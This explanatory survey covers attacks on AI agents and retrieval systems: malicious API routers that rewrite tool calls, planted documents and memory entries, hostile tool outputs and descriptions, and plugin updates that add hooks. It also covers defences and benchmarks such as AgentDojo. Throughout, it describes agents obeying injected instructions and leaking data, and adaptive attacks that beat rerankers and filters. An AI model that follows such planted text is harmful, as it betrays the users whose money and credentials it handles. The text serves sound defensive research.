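Ten of the 17 plugins send every conversation through the plugin company's own servers, so that company is in much the same position as a router. A router handles both requests and responses, and changes to requests need different defences from changes to responses.

When a router changes a request, the model receives the hidden edit, so the provider's filters and the model's training have a chance to counter it. Improving the model would not help if the router changes the response, because the model has already produced it. In the invoice case, the model might correctly call for a draft payment to the supplier's account, and the router could replace the account number before the application receives the call. The second-approver rule in the system prompt would not prevent this, because the model never sees the altered call before the application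 acts on it.

In an agent, though, a changed response also changes the model's next input, because the application adds the altered message and the resulting tool output to the context. From then on, the model works from a history that includes text it never generated, much like the forged conversations in Kaya's experiments.

Encryption does not prevent any of this. It protects the traffic from outsiders on the network, but the router is an endpoint because the developer has entered its address as the destination. A certificate check confirms that the application has reached the right router, but not that the router passed on the provider's response unchanged.

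A request may also pass through several routers in a row. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a practitioner's account of research on malicious routers, gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller. The reseller gets it from an aggregator, the aggregator uses a larger routing service, and that service contacts the company hosting the model. Each intermediary can read and change everything that passes through it, and the developer knows the address of only the first.

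### How often routers interfere

That account comes from *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic study of malicious routers. The researchers bought access to 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They registered an account with each router, connected a coding agent to it and gave the agent realistic programming tasks. The agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious commands could do no damage. The sandbox ran every tool call that came back while the researchers monitored it for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs. They also sent credentials they owned through the routers and monitored whether anyone used them.

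Nine routers, one paid and eight free, rewrote tool calls so that the agent would run an attacker's command or install an attacker's software. This count is conservative because it includes only routers that substituted something under an attacker's control. Seventeen free routers led to later use of a planted Amazon cloud credential, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet that held less than $50.

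Two of the nine routers hid their interference. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other interfered only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval and the project used one of two programming languages. A developer who tried either router briefly would probably have found nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues may also have missed routers that interfere only under other conditions.

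About 2% of the tested routers altered tool calls. Most of the tested routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones used one of two open-source templates. The researchers did not test enterprise services or well-known commercial routers, so the 2% figure does not cover them.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found no malicious additions in a different part of the market. In autumn 2026 they tested 20 routers, which they call relays, that sold access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They sent ordinary requests for code and installation instructions and confirmed no injected content in 3,332 responses. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues chose services with an English interface that took credit cards or PayPal, and they neither ran tools nor planted credentials. Their tests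 would have missed a router that injects content only during long, unsupervised sessions.

Liu's measurements concern altered responses and stolen credentials, so they would not reveal a router that adds text to requests. Wu and colleagues have some indirect evidence about such additions. They sent identical requests to the relays and the official services and compared the reported input token counts. For one question, the official service reported 36 tokens, while three relays reported more than 4,400. Five of the 20 relays reported between about 4,200 and 60,000 extra tokens for at least one model.

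A fixed surplus of several thousand tokens could mean that a relay put its own system prompt in front of every request, or that it inflated its count. The researchers could not tell which had happened. Some cases may have an innocent explanation, since the relay with the largest surplus seemed to wrap requests in instructions written for a coding program. At the one relay where the researchers could check both the surplus and the account balance, customers paid for the extra tokens.

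All five of these relays also gave answers that differed measurably from the official service's in both rounds of testing. Through one of them, Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of a set of factual and reasoning questions correctly, compared with 100% through the official service. The relay could have caused this gap by adding instructions or by secretly substituting a cheaper model. Another relay matched the official GPT-6 Astra in the first round but fell well short in the second, 11 to 18 days later. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly, which would make sense if it sent some requests to an older model.

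In the first round, four relays returned tool calls even though the request explicitly disabled tools. The calls were for a harmless dummy tool, most came from a single relay, and none appeared in the second round. The official services returned none in either round. Wu and colleagues can't say whether the relays created these calls or a model further along the chain ignored the setting. Either way, an application that runs every tool call it receives would have exceeded the permissions its developer set.

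An altered tool call does harm only if the agent acts on it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested whether four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) would do so, using 400 malicious samples. There were four types of alteration, ranging from crudely replacing the whole response to regenerating it so that the explanation fitted the malicious action. Without extra safeguards, the agents resisted none of the four types. This is particularly dangerous for coding agents because their tools usually run on the developer's own machine with the developer's authority, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* points out.

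### Honest routers that attackers take over

A router can expose its users' traffic even if its operator is honest. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that router operators use. Other people then used the key to generate 100 million tokens, and anyone who held it could see the traffic of more than seven coding sessions. The researchers could not always tell whether a router operator or somebody else had picked it up.

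The researchers also set up decoy routers with weak passwords and known flaws. Strangers made more than 40,000 unauthorised attempts to access them and eventually built the decoys into working services. About two billion tokens passed through the decoys, in traffic that included 99 credentials and 440 coding sessions from 398 projects or machines. The people running these sessions had no way of knowing that their requests were passing through a machine with a weak password. The researchers, or anyone who had broken in, could have altered any command in any of the sessions.

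Well-known software can also be compromised. LiteLLM is an open-source router that companies run themselves so that no outside service handles their requests. It has about 40,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and more than 240 million downloads from the software library Docker Hub. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the public index of Python packages. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, these versions harvested credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

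Accounts differ on how the attackers did it. Liu and colleagues and Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describe dependency confusion, which makes an installer fetch an attacker's package instead of the intended one. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* disputes this and traces the attack to a publishing credential stolen by compromising a security scanner called Trivy. The second version would be more worrying for users, because they would have installed the genuine package from the genuine account.

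The reported damage was theft, not rewritten prompts. But Help Net Security notes that the malicious code had access to every request and response on the affected systems. That access would also have let the attackers edit them.

People who run their own router also have to keep up with fixes for ordinary bugs. In August 2026, LiteLLM's developers fixed a flaw that had let any logged-in user make the router send its provider credentials to an address the user chose.

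### What the application can check

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a developer can add to the application without help from the router or the model provider. The figures below come from *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, which draws on the full paper.

| Defence | Rewritten commands | Swapped software packages | Changes that wait for a trigger | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
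| Allowlist of approved web domains and packages | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | Blocks 1.0% of harmless commands |
| Scoring of unusual tool calls | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | Flags 6.7% of harmless calls |
| Permanent log of requests and responses | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | About 1.26 kilobytes per entry |

The allowlist seems to work almost perfectly against attackers who don't adapt to it. In an adaptive test, where the attacker knew the rules and used only approved sources or files already on the machine, the malicious command got through every time. Liu and colleagues still rate the allowlist as the strongest defence that developers can deploy now. That rating seems fair for routers that make crude changes. The developer has to list packages as well as domains, because a swapped package can come from the same trusted site as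 the real one.

Scoring catches fewer attacks at a similar rate of false alarms. When the researchers tuned it to flag only 1% of harmless calls, it caught 43.5% of the rewritten commands and almost none of the swapped packages. The log doesn't block attacks, but after an incident investigators can use it to find which sessions went through a bad router and which credentials to replace. All these results come from synthetic data the researchers generated, so the rates in real use could be quite different.

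*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* similarly found that, with Claude Code, an allowlist and a review of each response by a second language model both reduced the number of successful attacks, but neither stopped them all.

These defences can judge whether a command looks dangerous but not whether the model produced it, because the application has only the response that the router delivered and no original to compare it with. Liu and colleagues therefore want model providers to sign their responses, and they found no major provider that did so for tool calls. Signing responses would not stop a router from stealing secrets in the request, which it reads before the provider does. Developers can limit that loss by keeping credentials out of the context and giving each one as few permissions as possible.

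A person who approves each command can also catch changes that make the command look wrong. Many people who use coding agents skip this check. Of the 440 sessions that passed through the decoy routers, 401 ran commands without human approval.

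## Planted documents in retrieval systems

An attacker who can't take over an extension or a router can still get text into the model's input by planting a document where an uncompromised retriever will find it. The document might be an edited Wikipedia page, a new website, a file in a company's shared folder, or a customer review that a chatbot plugin scrapes.

### How a retriever chooses passages

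A retriever compares the embedding of the question with the embeddings of passages from the system's documents. Each embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, so the comparison is simple arithmetic.

A common score is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the bookkeeper's question about the supplier's bank account becomes the vector (0.8, 0.6). A passage about the supplier's bank details, with the vector (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A passage about holiday leave, with the vector (−0.6, 0.8), scores 0.

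The system ranks the passages and keeps the top *k*, often five or ten. Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question and a candidate passage together. It estimates relevance more accurately than the dot product but takes longer, so it is run only on a shortlist. The application then inserts the selected passages into the context, usually with an instruction to answer from them.

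None of these steps checks whether a passage is true. A passage with the wrong account number is about the same subject as one with the right number, so it can score just as well.

### Two conditions for a planted document

According to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), a planted text must rank among the top *k* passages for the attacker's chosen question and then lead the model to give the attacker's chosen answer.

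PoisonedRAG builds each planted text from two parts, one that repeats the question so the system will retrieve the text and one that argues for the false answer. On Natural Questions, a standard collection of factual questions, this attack succeeded 97% of the time. Either part alone was less effective. Texts that only repeated the question took all of the top five search results, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Texts that only argued for the false answer took about half of those places and succeeded 69% of the time.

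For that result, the researchers planted five texts per question in a database of 2.7 million. They assumed an attacker who could not see the database or query the retriever or the model. The test used Google's PaLM 2 and 100 questions with short factual answers. The attack also succeeded on 99% of questions from HotpotQA, which often require facts from more than one passage, and 91% of those from MS MARCO, which draws on web pages. It succeeded about as often against GPT-4, at 92% to 97%. A chatbot built on 21 million Wikipedia passages gave the attacker's answer to 95% of the Natural Questions targets.

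The attack is also narrow. When the researchers asked 1,000 other questions, the planted texts appeared in the results for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. A company that monitored only its assistant's overall accuracy would probably not notice the attack.

### The share of planted passages

Suppose the five best genuine passages for the bookkeeper's question score 0.84, 0.81, 0.77, 0.72 and 0.70, and an attacker plants two passages that score 0.90 and 0.88. With *k* = 5, the model receives both planted passages and the top three genuine ones. The attacker has added two false statements and pushed out two passages that might have contradicted them.

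Zou and colleagues measured how much this share matters by varying the number of planted texts among the five that the model received. These are the results for Natural Questions:

| Planted passages out of five | Share of the retrieved text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 48% |
| 2 | 40% | 76% |
| 3 | 60% | 84% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

A single planted passage succeeds almost half the time, although one or two would never win a majority vote among five passages that all answered the question. This is probably partly because many genuine passages are on the right subject but don't contain the answer, so the planted passage may be the only one that answers directly.

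Retrieving more passages reduces the share that are planted but does not stop the attack. With 50 passages, of which at most five were planted, the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. The longer context also takes more compute to process, and an attacker can respond by planting more texts.

The share of retrieved passages that are planted also affects detection. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested a detector that looks for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores. With one planted passage, it caught 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's target. With five, it caught none, presumably because little or no genuine text was left for the planted passages to stand out against.

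### False facts and planted instructions

A planted document can contain an instruction, such as one telling the assistant to pay a different account, or a false claim, such as a notice that the supplier changed banks in March. Planting an instruction is a form of indirect prompt injection.

The notice contains no command, so a filter that searches for commands cannot find it, and training a model to ignore commands in retrieved text won't help. Catching the notice requires knowing the right account number or having a reason to distrust the document.

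Planting false facts can also work better than planting instructions. Zou and colleagues planted instructions to give the false answer, and included the question in them so that they would rank well. The instructions succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 97% for PoisonedRAG, which plants false facts. The rates were closer on HotpotQA, at 93% and 99%.

Simple defenses did little to stop the attack. A filter for badly written text could not separate the false passages from genuine ones, because a language model had written them fluently. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because every planted text was different. Rewording the user's question before the search helped slightly, cutting the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%.

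Dahal and Xiong describe a subtler version in which the model reaches the false answer only by combining the planted passage with a genuine one. For example, a planted note might say that a sister company now handles the supplier's payments, while the sister company's real account number is already on file. Checking each passage for the wrong account number would find nothing.

### Whether the early success rates hold

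PoisonedRAG's rates came from a simple system with a retriever, a model and nothing in between. *Confundo* (2026) points out that researchers often tested such attacks on documents too short to need splitting. In later tests on more realistic systems, the original attack does much worse.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, added a reranker trained on ordinary documents from the same field, with no examples of attacks. They also appended the user's question to every candidate document, which removed the advantage of planted texts that repeat it. The table shows attack success rates for two rerankers on 500 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with Llama 3 8B writing the answers.

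| Planted text | No reranker | MiniLM reranker | ELECTRA reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to give the false answer | 67% | 2% | 5% |
| PoisonedRAG | 73% | 35% | 32% |
| Plain false statement | 37% | 28% | 30% |

The reranker nearly eliminated the planted instructions, which look out of place when a model reads them alongside the question. It had much less effect on plain false statements, which look like ordinary answers.

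Yang and colleagues also tested the two versions of CorruptRAG, an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) that plants only one text per question. Without a reranker, both versions succeeded about 85% of the time. With a reranker, the first version's success rate fell to between 3% and 7%, and the second's to about 27%.

Splitting documents also hinders the attacker. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max, on three question collections. The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 84% to 93% of the time with a retriever alone, but only 12% to 17% of the time once the system also split documents and reranked the passages. To see why, the researchers divided the similarity score of a planted document's best passage by the score of the whole document. For passages of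 128 characters, the median ratio was 0.32, well below the roughly 0.70 needed to get through reranking reliably.

But 128 characters is only about 20 words. At 512 characters the median rose to roughly 0.7. Many systems use even longer passages, which could hold a short planted text whole. Splitting may therefore protect systems less in practice than these results suggest.

It also disappears when the attacker prepares for it. Nie and colleagues designed an attack for systems that split and rerank, and it succeeded 89% to 96% of the time. The attacker didn't know the exact passage length or have the system's own models, but did have openly available models of the same type. With each of four published defences, the attack still succeeded 65% to 86% of the time. Yang and colleagues also report a strong attack on systems with rerankers, even with a single planted document. So the early success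 rates greatly overstate how well the original texts would work against a realistic system, but they are a fair guide to what an attacker who adapts can achieve in a laboratory.

Newer models resist somewhat better, though the evidence is thin. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested five models on 15 scenarios, using pairs of planted documents that work only if the retriever returns both. Success ranged from 47% for GPT-5.3 to 93% for Llama 4, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 60%. With so few scenarios, each one changes the rate by almost seven points. Changing the retriever made a clearer difference. Search by embeddings alone returned both documents in 38% of attempts, while hybrid search, which also matches keywords, never returned both. That result applies only to attacks that need two documents, not to a single planted passage that works on its own.

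Telling the model to be careful has produced contradictory results. *DisarmRAG* (2025) found that system prompts telling the model to scrutinise retrieved text cut the average success rate of earlier attacks from 82% to 22%. But when Dahal and Xiong added a warning about unreliable evidence, Llama 3 8B endorsed the attacker's answer on HotpotQA 61% of the time, up from 35%. The wording and the models differed, which may explain some of the gap. *DisarmRAG* attributes the improvement to models checking the text against what they already know. That can work for a capital city, but a model has no prior knowledge of a small supplier's bank account. Private facts like this are a main reason for using RAG.

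All these figures also depend on how researchers count successes. Many studies count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the response. With one planted passage on HotpotQA, Dahal and Xiong found the attacker's answer in 60 of 100 responses, but a language model used as a judge classified only 35 as endorsing it. Zou and colleagues had found a much smaller gap when they checked their own results by hand. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, the success rate fell from 97% to 92%. The difference probably arises because a model that receives mostly genuine passages often mentions the false answer to question it.

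### Text that stays in memory

Many assistants keep a long-term memory of notes that they save in one session and retrieve in later ones. The retrieval works much as it does for documents, but the assistant writes the notes itself. An outsider without access to the memory can therefore still get text into it by influencing what the assistant saves.

In the invoice case, the supplier's PDF might include a false notice that the supplier's bank details have changed, and the assistant might save this as a useful fact. A month later, the bookkeeper asks for another payment to the same supplier. The assistant retrieves its note and uses the false account number, even though the new invoice is genuine. Closing the first conversation or deleting the PDF would not have removed the note.

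*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, treats this gap between planting and activation as a recurring feature. The gap makes attacks harder to detect because nothing harmful has happened when the assistant saves the note, and the document that caused the harm may be gone by the time the harm occurs.

Chu reports that MINJA, an attack on agent memory, got its entries stored in 98.2% of attempts using only ordinary queries. This rate doesn't measure how often the stored entries later caused harm. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey, which runs to April 2026, measures attacks that carry over from one session to another.

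Evidence from real use is weaker. Chu's list of "production incidents" includes a document from a routine web search that corrupts an agent's memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later. But the entry describes what such a document can do and names no product, date or victim.

One remedy is to delete bad notes from the assistant's memory afterwards, but someone first has to find them among the good ones. This is much easier if the assistant recorded where each note came from.

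### Answering from each passage separately

In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the passages together, so one planted passage can affect how it uses the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question separately for each passage or small group of passages. The system then combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of any one of them.

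The idea is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where the system can count one vote per passage. Suppose it retrieves *k* = 10 passages and the attacker plants *k′* of them. The planted passages push out the lowest-ranked genuine ones, leaving 10 − *k′* genuine votes. If the leading answer is ahead by more than *k′* among those votes, the attacker cannot change the result, whatever the planted passages contain.

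With one planted passage, nine genuine votes remain. If they split six to three, the answer is safe because the attacker can only narrow the margin to six to four. If they split five to four, the attacker can force a tie, and the guarantee fails. With five planted passages, even a unanimous vote from the five genuine ones can only tie, so the guarantee falls to zero once half the passages are planted.

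Free text needs a different way of combining answers, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword, then asks the model to write a final response from the common keywords. The other adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token after reading each passage separately. A probability can't exceed 1, so each planted passage can add at most 1 to a token's total.

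Xiang and colleagues could then prove that, for some questions, no planted passage could prevent a correct answer. With Mistral 7B and ten passages, the keyword version answered 71% of a set of short news questions correctly when no passage was planted, and was guaranteed to answer 38% correctly when one was. For the 33% that make up the difference, the proof does not rule out a successful attack. For multiple-choice questions, the figures were 81% and 71%. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence, which makes it a much stronger assurance than surviving a particular set of attacks.

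The defense barely changed accuracy on short questions in most cases, though one version lowered it from 69% to 62%. It reduced the quality of longer answers more. When Mistral 7B wrote short biographies, its quality score fell from 78 out of 100 to between 63 and 71. Responses also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. Putting three passages in each group recovered the seven points lost on short questions, but it weakened the guarantee, since one planted passage could then spoil a larger share of the votes.

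Questions that require facts from several passages are harder because separating the passages can also separate the facts needed to answer them. Xiang and colleagues left such questions to future work. Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted keyword version of this defense with one of five passages planted. On Natural Questions, it reduced endorsement of the attacker's answer from 42% to 20%. On HotpotQA, it removed the attacker's answer from 15 responses but introduced it into 15 others.

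TrustRAG, which filters suspicious passages and tries to resolve conflicts between the rest, did better in the same test. It cut endorsement to 7% on Natural Questions and from 35% to 11% on HotpotQA. But it offers no comparable guarantee, and the attack that Nie and colleagues designed for realistic systems still succeeded against it 68% to 79% of the time. Some of those successes may be responses that mentioned the false answer but rejected it, as TrustRAG's responses often did in Dahal and Xiong's test.

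RobustRAG's guarantee also assumes that at most *k′* of the retrieved passages are planted, a limit that RobustRAG does not enforce. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, the attacker filled nearly all of the top five. Xiang and colleagues argue that a small *k′* is realistic for web search, where it is hard to capture most of the top results. The assumption is less safe for a company folder that many people can edit. The limit also applies to passages rather than documents, so one long planted document could account for several of the *k′* passages.

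Voting works only if several genuine passages contain the answer. If a supplier's correct account number appears in just one record, for example, a single planted notice is enough to force a tie. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person could not answer reliably from the retrieved passages alone unless the useful genuine ones outnumbered the malicious ones.

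## Tool outputs and tool descriptions written by outsiders

A basic RAG system fetches some passages and then answers. An agent keeps calling tools and chooses the next one partly based on what the last one returned, so an outsider's text can change what the agent does as well as what it answers.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Les Dissonances*, write the agent loop as two operations. Let *Sᵢ* be the context at step *i* and *D* the descriptions of all the available tools. The model selects one or more tools, *Tᵢ*, and the application runs them and gets an output, *sᵢ*:

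*Tᵢ* = select(*Sᵢ*, *D*)

*sᵢ* = exec(*Tᵢ*, *Sᵢ*)

Adding *sᵢ* to the context gives *Sᵢ₊₁*, the starting point for the next step.

Outside text can enter this loop through *sᵢ* when a tool returns something an outsider wrote, such as an email from the bookkeeper's supplier. It can also enter through *D* when an outsider wrote a tool's description.

### Honest tools that return hostile text

An email tool is supposed to return the messages in an inbox, and anyone who knows the address can send one. A search tool returns pages that strangers wrote. As with a retriever, confirming that either tool is genuine does not establish whether the text it returns can be trusted.

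*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the user, the model and the software that runs the tools as trustworthy, but not the content that the tools return.

The same problem arises with material that looks internal. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work from the same tickets, logs, alerts and chat messages as network engineers. In 80 of its scenarios, the item the agent read contained an attack. Half of these attacks bluntly told the agent to ignore policy, and the other half were more plausible, such as a false claim that a manager had approved a change. With no defence, three models together chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attempts.

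All three models are small and old, with seven or eight billion parameters, so that rate is weak evidence about current ones. But the paper's distinction between evidence and authorisation is useful for any model. A ticket that describes an approval is only evidence of it, because only the company's change-management system can grant approval.

Agents sometimes need to follow instructions in outside text. To install software, for example, an agent reads the project's README, a file of setup instructions, and carries out the steps. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, built a benchmark from 500 real README files with added instructions that would leak private data. A commercial agent leaked the data in up to 85% of attempts. The instruction's position in the file made little difference, and agents also followed links to other files and acted on what they found there. In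 a separate test, none of the 15 participants noticed the attack.

Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much the user leaves open. The bookkeeper could give the exact amount and account number, ask the assistant to pay the attached invoice, or tell it to do whatever the supplier's latest email asks. Attacks succeeded much more often with requests of the last type, probably because the user has told the assistant to take instructions from the email, so an attacker's instruction there looks like part of the job.

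### How one output affects later steps

The model rereads earlier tool outputs each time it chooses a tool, so an instruction that does nothing at first can take effect later. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, point out that planted text could tell an agent to wait until the user makes a request that requires the tools the attack needs. If the bookkeeper's assistant reads a hostile email while summarising her inbox, the attack might not begin until an hour later, when she asks it to make a payment.

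False data can spread in the same way even when it contains no instruction. In one of Li, Cui and colleagues' tests, a malicious tool changed the company that an agent was looking up from Netflix to Nike. The genuine price tool worked correctly but looked up the wrong company. They note that a trading agent could then place a mistaken order. An attacker could achieve a similar effect by altering a tool call at a router, but using a malicious tool doesn't require control of the connection.

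There is less evidence about long chains of steps than about single steps. *NetInjectBench* evaluates only the agent's first choice of tool and leaves multi-step attacks to future work. Its figures would not capture an attack in which the agent's first call is harmless but a later one does damage.

### Attacks through tool descriptions

Tool descriptions are in the context before the model makes any call, so a hostile one can affect the model even if the model never uses that tool. Users seldom see these descriptions. The bookkeeper might know that her assistant has a currency converter without having read the description that the converter's developer wrote for the model.

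Training a model to distrust tool descriptions is hard because the model needs them to use tools properly. Insistent wording is not a reliable warning sign either. Li, Cui and colleagues found popular, harmless tools whose descriptions contained instructions that the model must always use them in certain situations.

Their study, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, examines tools that enter a workflow because they are described as related to another tool. A malicious tool might be described as preparing the other tool's input or checking its output. In the invoice case, it could be listed as a way to verify account numbers for the payment tool. The model treats this as a sensible extra step and runs the malicious tool just before or after the genuine one.

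A malicious tool can even work as described. But once it is in the workflow, it can request information that other tools produced, such as an address or a document, and send it to the attacker. It can also return altered data for the agent to use. In one experiment, the model used a malicious tool to look up something it could have supplied correctly by itself.

To measure the risk, the researchers built a scanner that creates a malicious companion for an ordinary tool and tests it on realistic tasks. They ran it on 66 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular kits for building agents. The companions got into the workflows of 50 tools, collected data in 48 cases and altered data in 45.

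The first of these figures, which the paper reports as 75%, is the share of published tools whose presence a malicious tool could exploit, not the share that are themselves malicious. The researchers counted a tool as vulnerable if the attack worked at least once in five attempts, with the malicious tool running either before or after the genuine one. The attack was often much more reliable than that minimum. For the vulnerable tools, the median success rate was 100% when the malicious tool ran first, and 60% or 80%, depending on the kit, when it ran second.

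Most of the tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but the researchers also tried two open-weight models. When the companion ran first, it succeeded 75% of the time with GPT-4o, 58% with GPT-OSS 120B and 26% with Llama 4 Scout. The Llama model often failed because it called tools in the wrong order or with invalid values. Its lower rate is due more to these errors than to resistance to the attack, so a newer model that handles tools better would not necessarily be safer.

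Four existing defences made little difference in a smaller test with ten of the tools. The companion ran before the genuine tool 78% of the time without them and 60% to 77% of the time with them. Most of these defences look for strange instructions in a tool's output or for tools unrelated to the task. The companion passes both checks because its output is on topic and its stated purpose is relevant. Another system asks users to approve each transfer of data between tools, but a request from an account checker to see an account number would look reasonable.

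The attack works only if the malicious tool is available to the agent. This is plausible because developers often import tools in bundles, as LangChain's documentation recommends, and some platforms let anyone publish a tool without review.

### Changes after approval

A review at installation covers only what a tool contains on that day, as with browser extensions. Li, Cui and colleagues found that some tools fetch their descriptions from the developer's server each time they start. The model can therefore receive text written after somebody approved the tool. Ordinary updates create the same problem.

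*A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied updates to plugins for agent harnesses, the software that runs an agent, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI. Many harnesses support hooks, settings that run a command automatically when a certain event occurs, such as the start of a session or a change to a file. The harness runs the command itself, so the model does not choose it and may never see it.

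In the attack, the user installs a harmless plugin, and the attacker later publishes an update under the same name that adds a hook. The researchers found that Claude Code loaded the new hooks without notifying the user or asking for approval again, so approval of the original plugin also covered its later updates.

The researchers tested 40 attack cases on 25 combinations of harness and model, 1,000 runs in total. Of these, 77.0% achieved the attacker's full aim, 3.4% achieved part of it, and the harness explicitly blocked none. Success ranged from 52.5% on Claude Code to 92.5% on a harness called Hermes. Each run assumed that the user had already installed the plugin and received the update, so these rates do not measure how often an attacker would reach a real victim.

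Many of the attacks stole files or used the computer's resources, which doesn't have to involve the model's input. But one type secretly changed a tool's output before the model read it, and succeeded 71% of the time on average across the seven harnesses. The tool and the model would both have worked correctly during such an attack.

A better model would offer little protection against hooks that run commands directly. In the harnesses Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenClaw, changing the model hardly affected the attack success rate. The researchers also turned 50 malicious tool descriptions from earlier research into hooks that only added text to the context, so the model still had to choose the harmful action. These succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 92% for hooks that acted directly on the same targets. The gap is not entirely due to the model, because the hook never started in 12 of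 the 22 failures.

The obvious remedy is to stop new hooks from inheriting the plugin's old approval. The paper reports that this cuts attack success to 0%, but that figure follows from the design rather than from measurement, since the blocked hooks never load. Li, Zhang and colleagues recommend separate authorisation for each changed hook and tight limits on what hooks may do. If a hook can alter a tool's output, they want the harness to keep the original.

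Separate authorisation depends on someone reading the request, and people who approve dozens of updates may stop reading them. Automatic scanning is not yet a good substitute. Microsoft Defender detected none of 40 malicious plugins, and adding two sets of scanning rules that the researchers configured brought the total to only 21.

### How AgentDojo measures harm

Researchers need to know both whether an attack worked and whether the agent still did its job. AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, measures these separately. It simulates four settings: an office with email and a calendar, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Its first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker tasks, and it paired every user task with every attacker task in the same setting, for a total of 629 pairs. The bank, for example, had 16 user tasks and nine attacker tasks, making 144 pairs.

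In each test, the agent works on the user's task with simulated tools, one of which returns text containing the attack. Ordinary code then checks the result, for instance whether money left the account. The researchers chose not to use a language model as the judge because an attack that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

AgentDojo reports three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
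- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's task.

The last two need not add up to 100%, because an agent can fail at both tasks.

The original results, from 2024, are now mainly of historical interest. Even without an attack, the best models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks. The strongest version of the main attack succeeded against GPT-4o in about 48% of cases, and in 92% of cases in the Slack setting, where the attacker controlled much of the text that tools returned. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. This was partly because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to do it, so a low attack success rate can mean that the agent is incompetent.

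One simple defence cut the rate to 7.5%. Before reading any outside text, the model chose the tools it would need, and the application removed the rest. An agent summarising emails, for example, then cannot send one. Debenedetti and colleagues explain that this defence fails when an agent can't know which tools it will need until it sees the first result, or when the tools for the user's task are also enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of the test cases. The bookkeeper's assistant has the second problem, because a fraudster needs only the payment tool that she uses. Removing tools also doesn't stop a hotel listing from persuading the agent to recommend that hotel.

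AgentDojo has grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *agentdojo inspect*, a version listed in the US government's data catalogue, adds bulk data theft and a setting in which the agent uses a command line. Researchers still use AgentDojo to compare models. For example, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to compare 13 models from six providers.

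### What newer benchmarks found missing

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) identifies two shortcuts that let a defence do well on AgentDojo. The first is to make the agent stick to its first plan, which works because only six of the 97 tasks require a change of plan. The second is to ignore every instruction in outside text, which loses little because AgentDojo's outside text contains few helpful ones. Real pages contain many, such as a request to log in before paying.

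The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks, each of which requires both replanning and following a helpful instruction from outside. The tasks are also longer, averaging 7.1 steps compared with 3.5. AgentDyn confines hostile text to more realistic places, such as an advertising banner, whereas AgentDojo sometimes put it in the main body of an innocent person's website, where an outsider could not normally write.

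These are the results for some of the defences with GPT-4o:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| PIGuard, which screens out suspected attacks | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Tool filter, which removes tools in advance | 8% | 5% | 4% |
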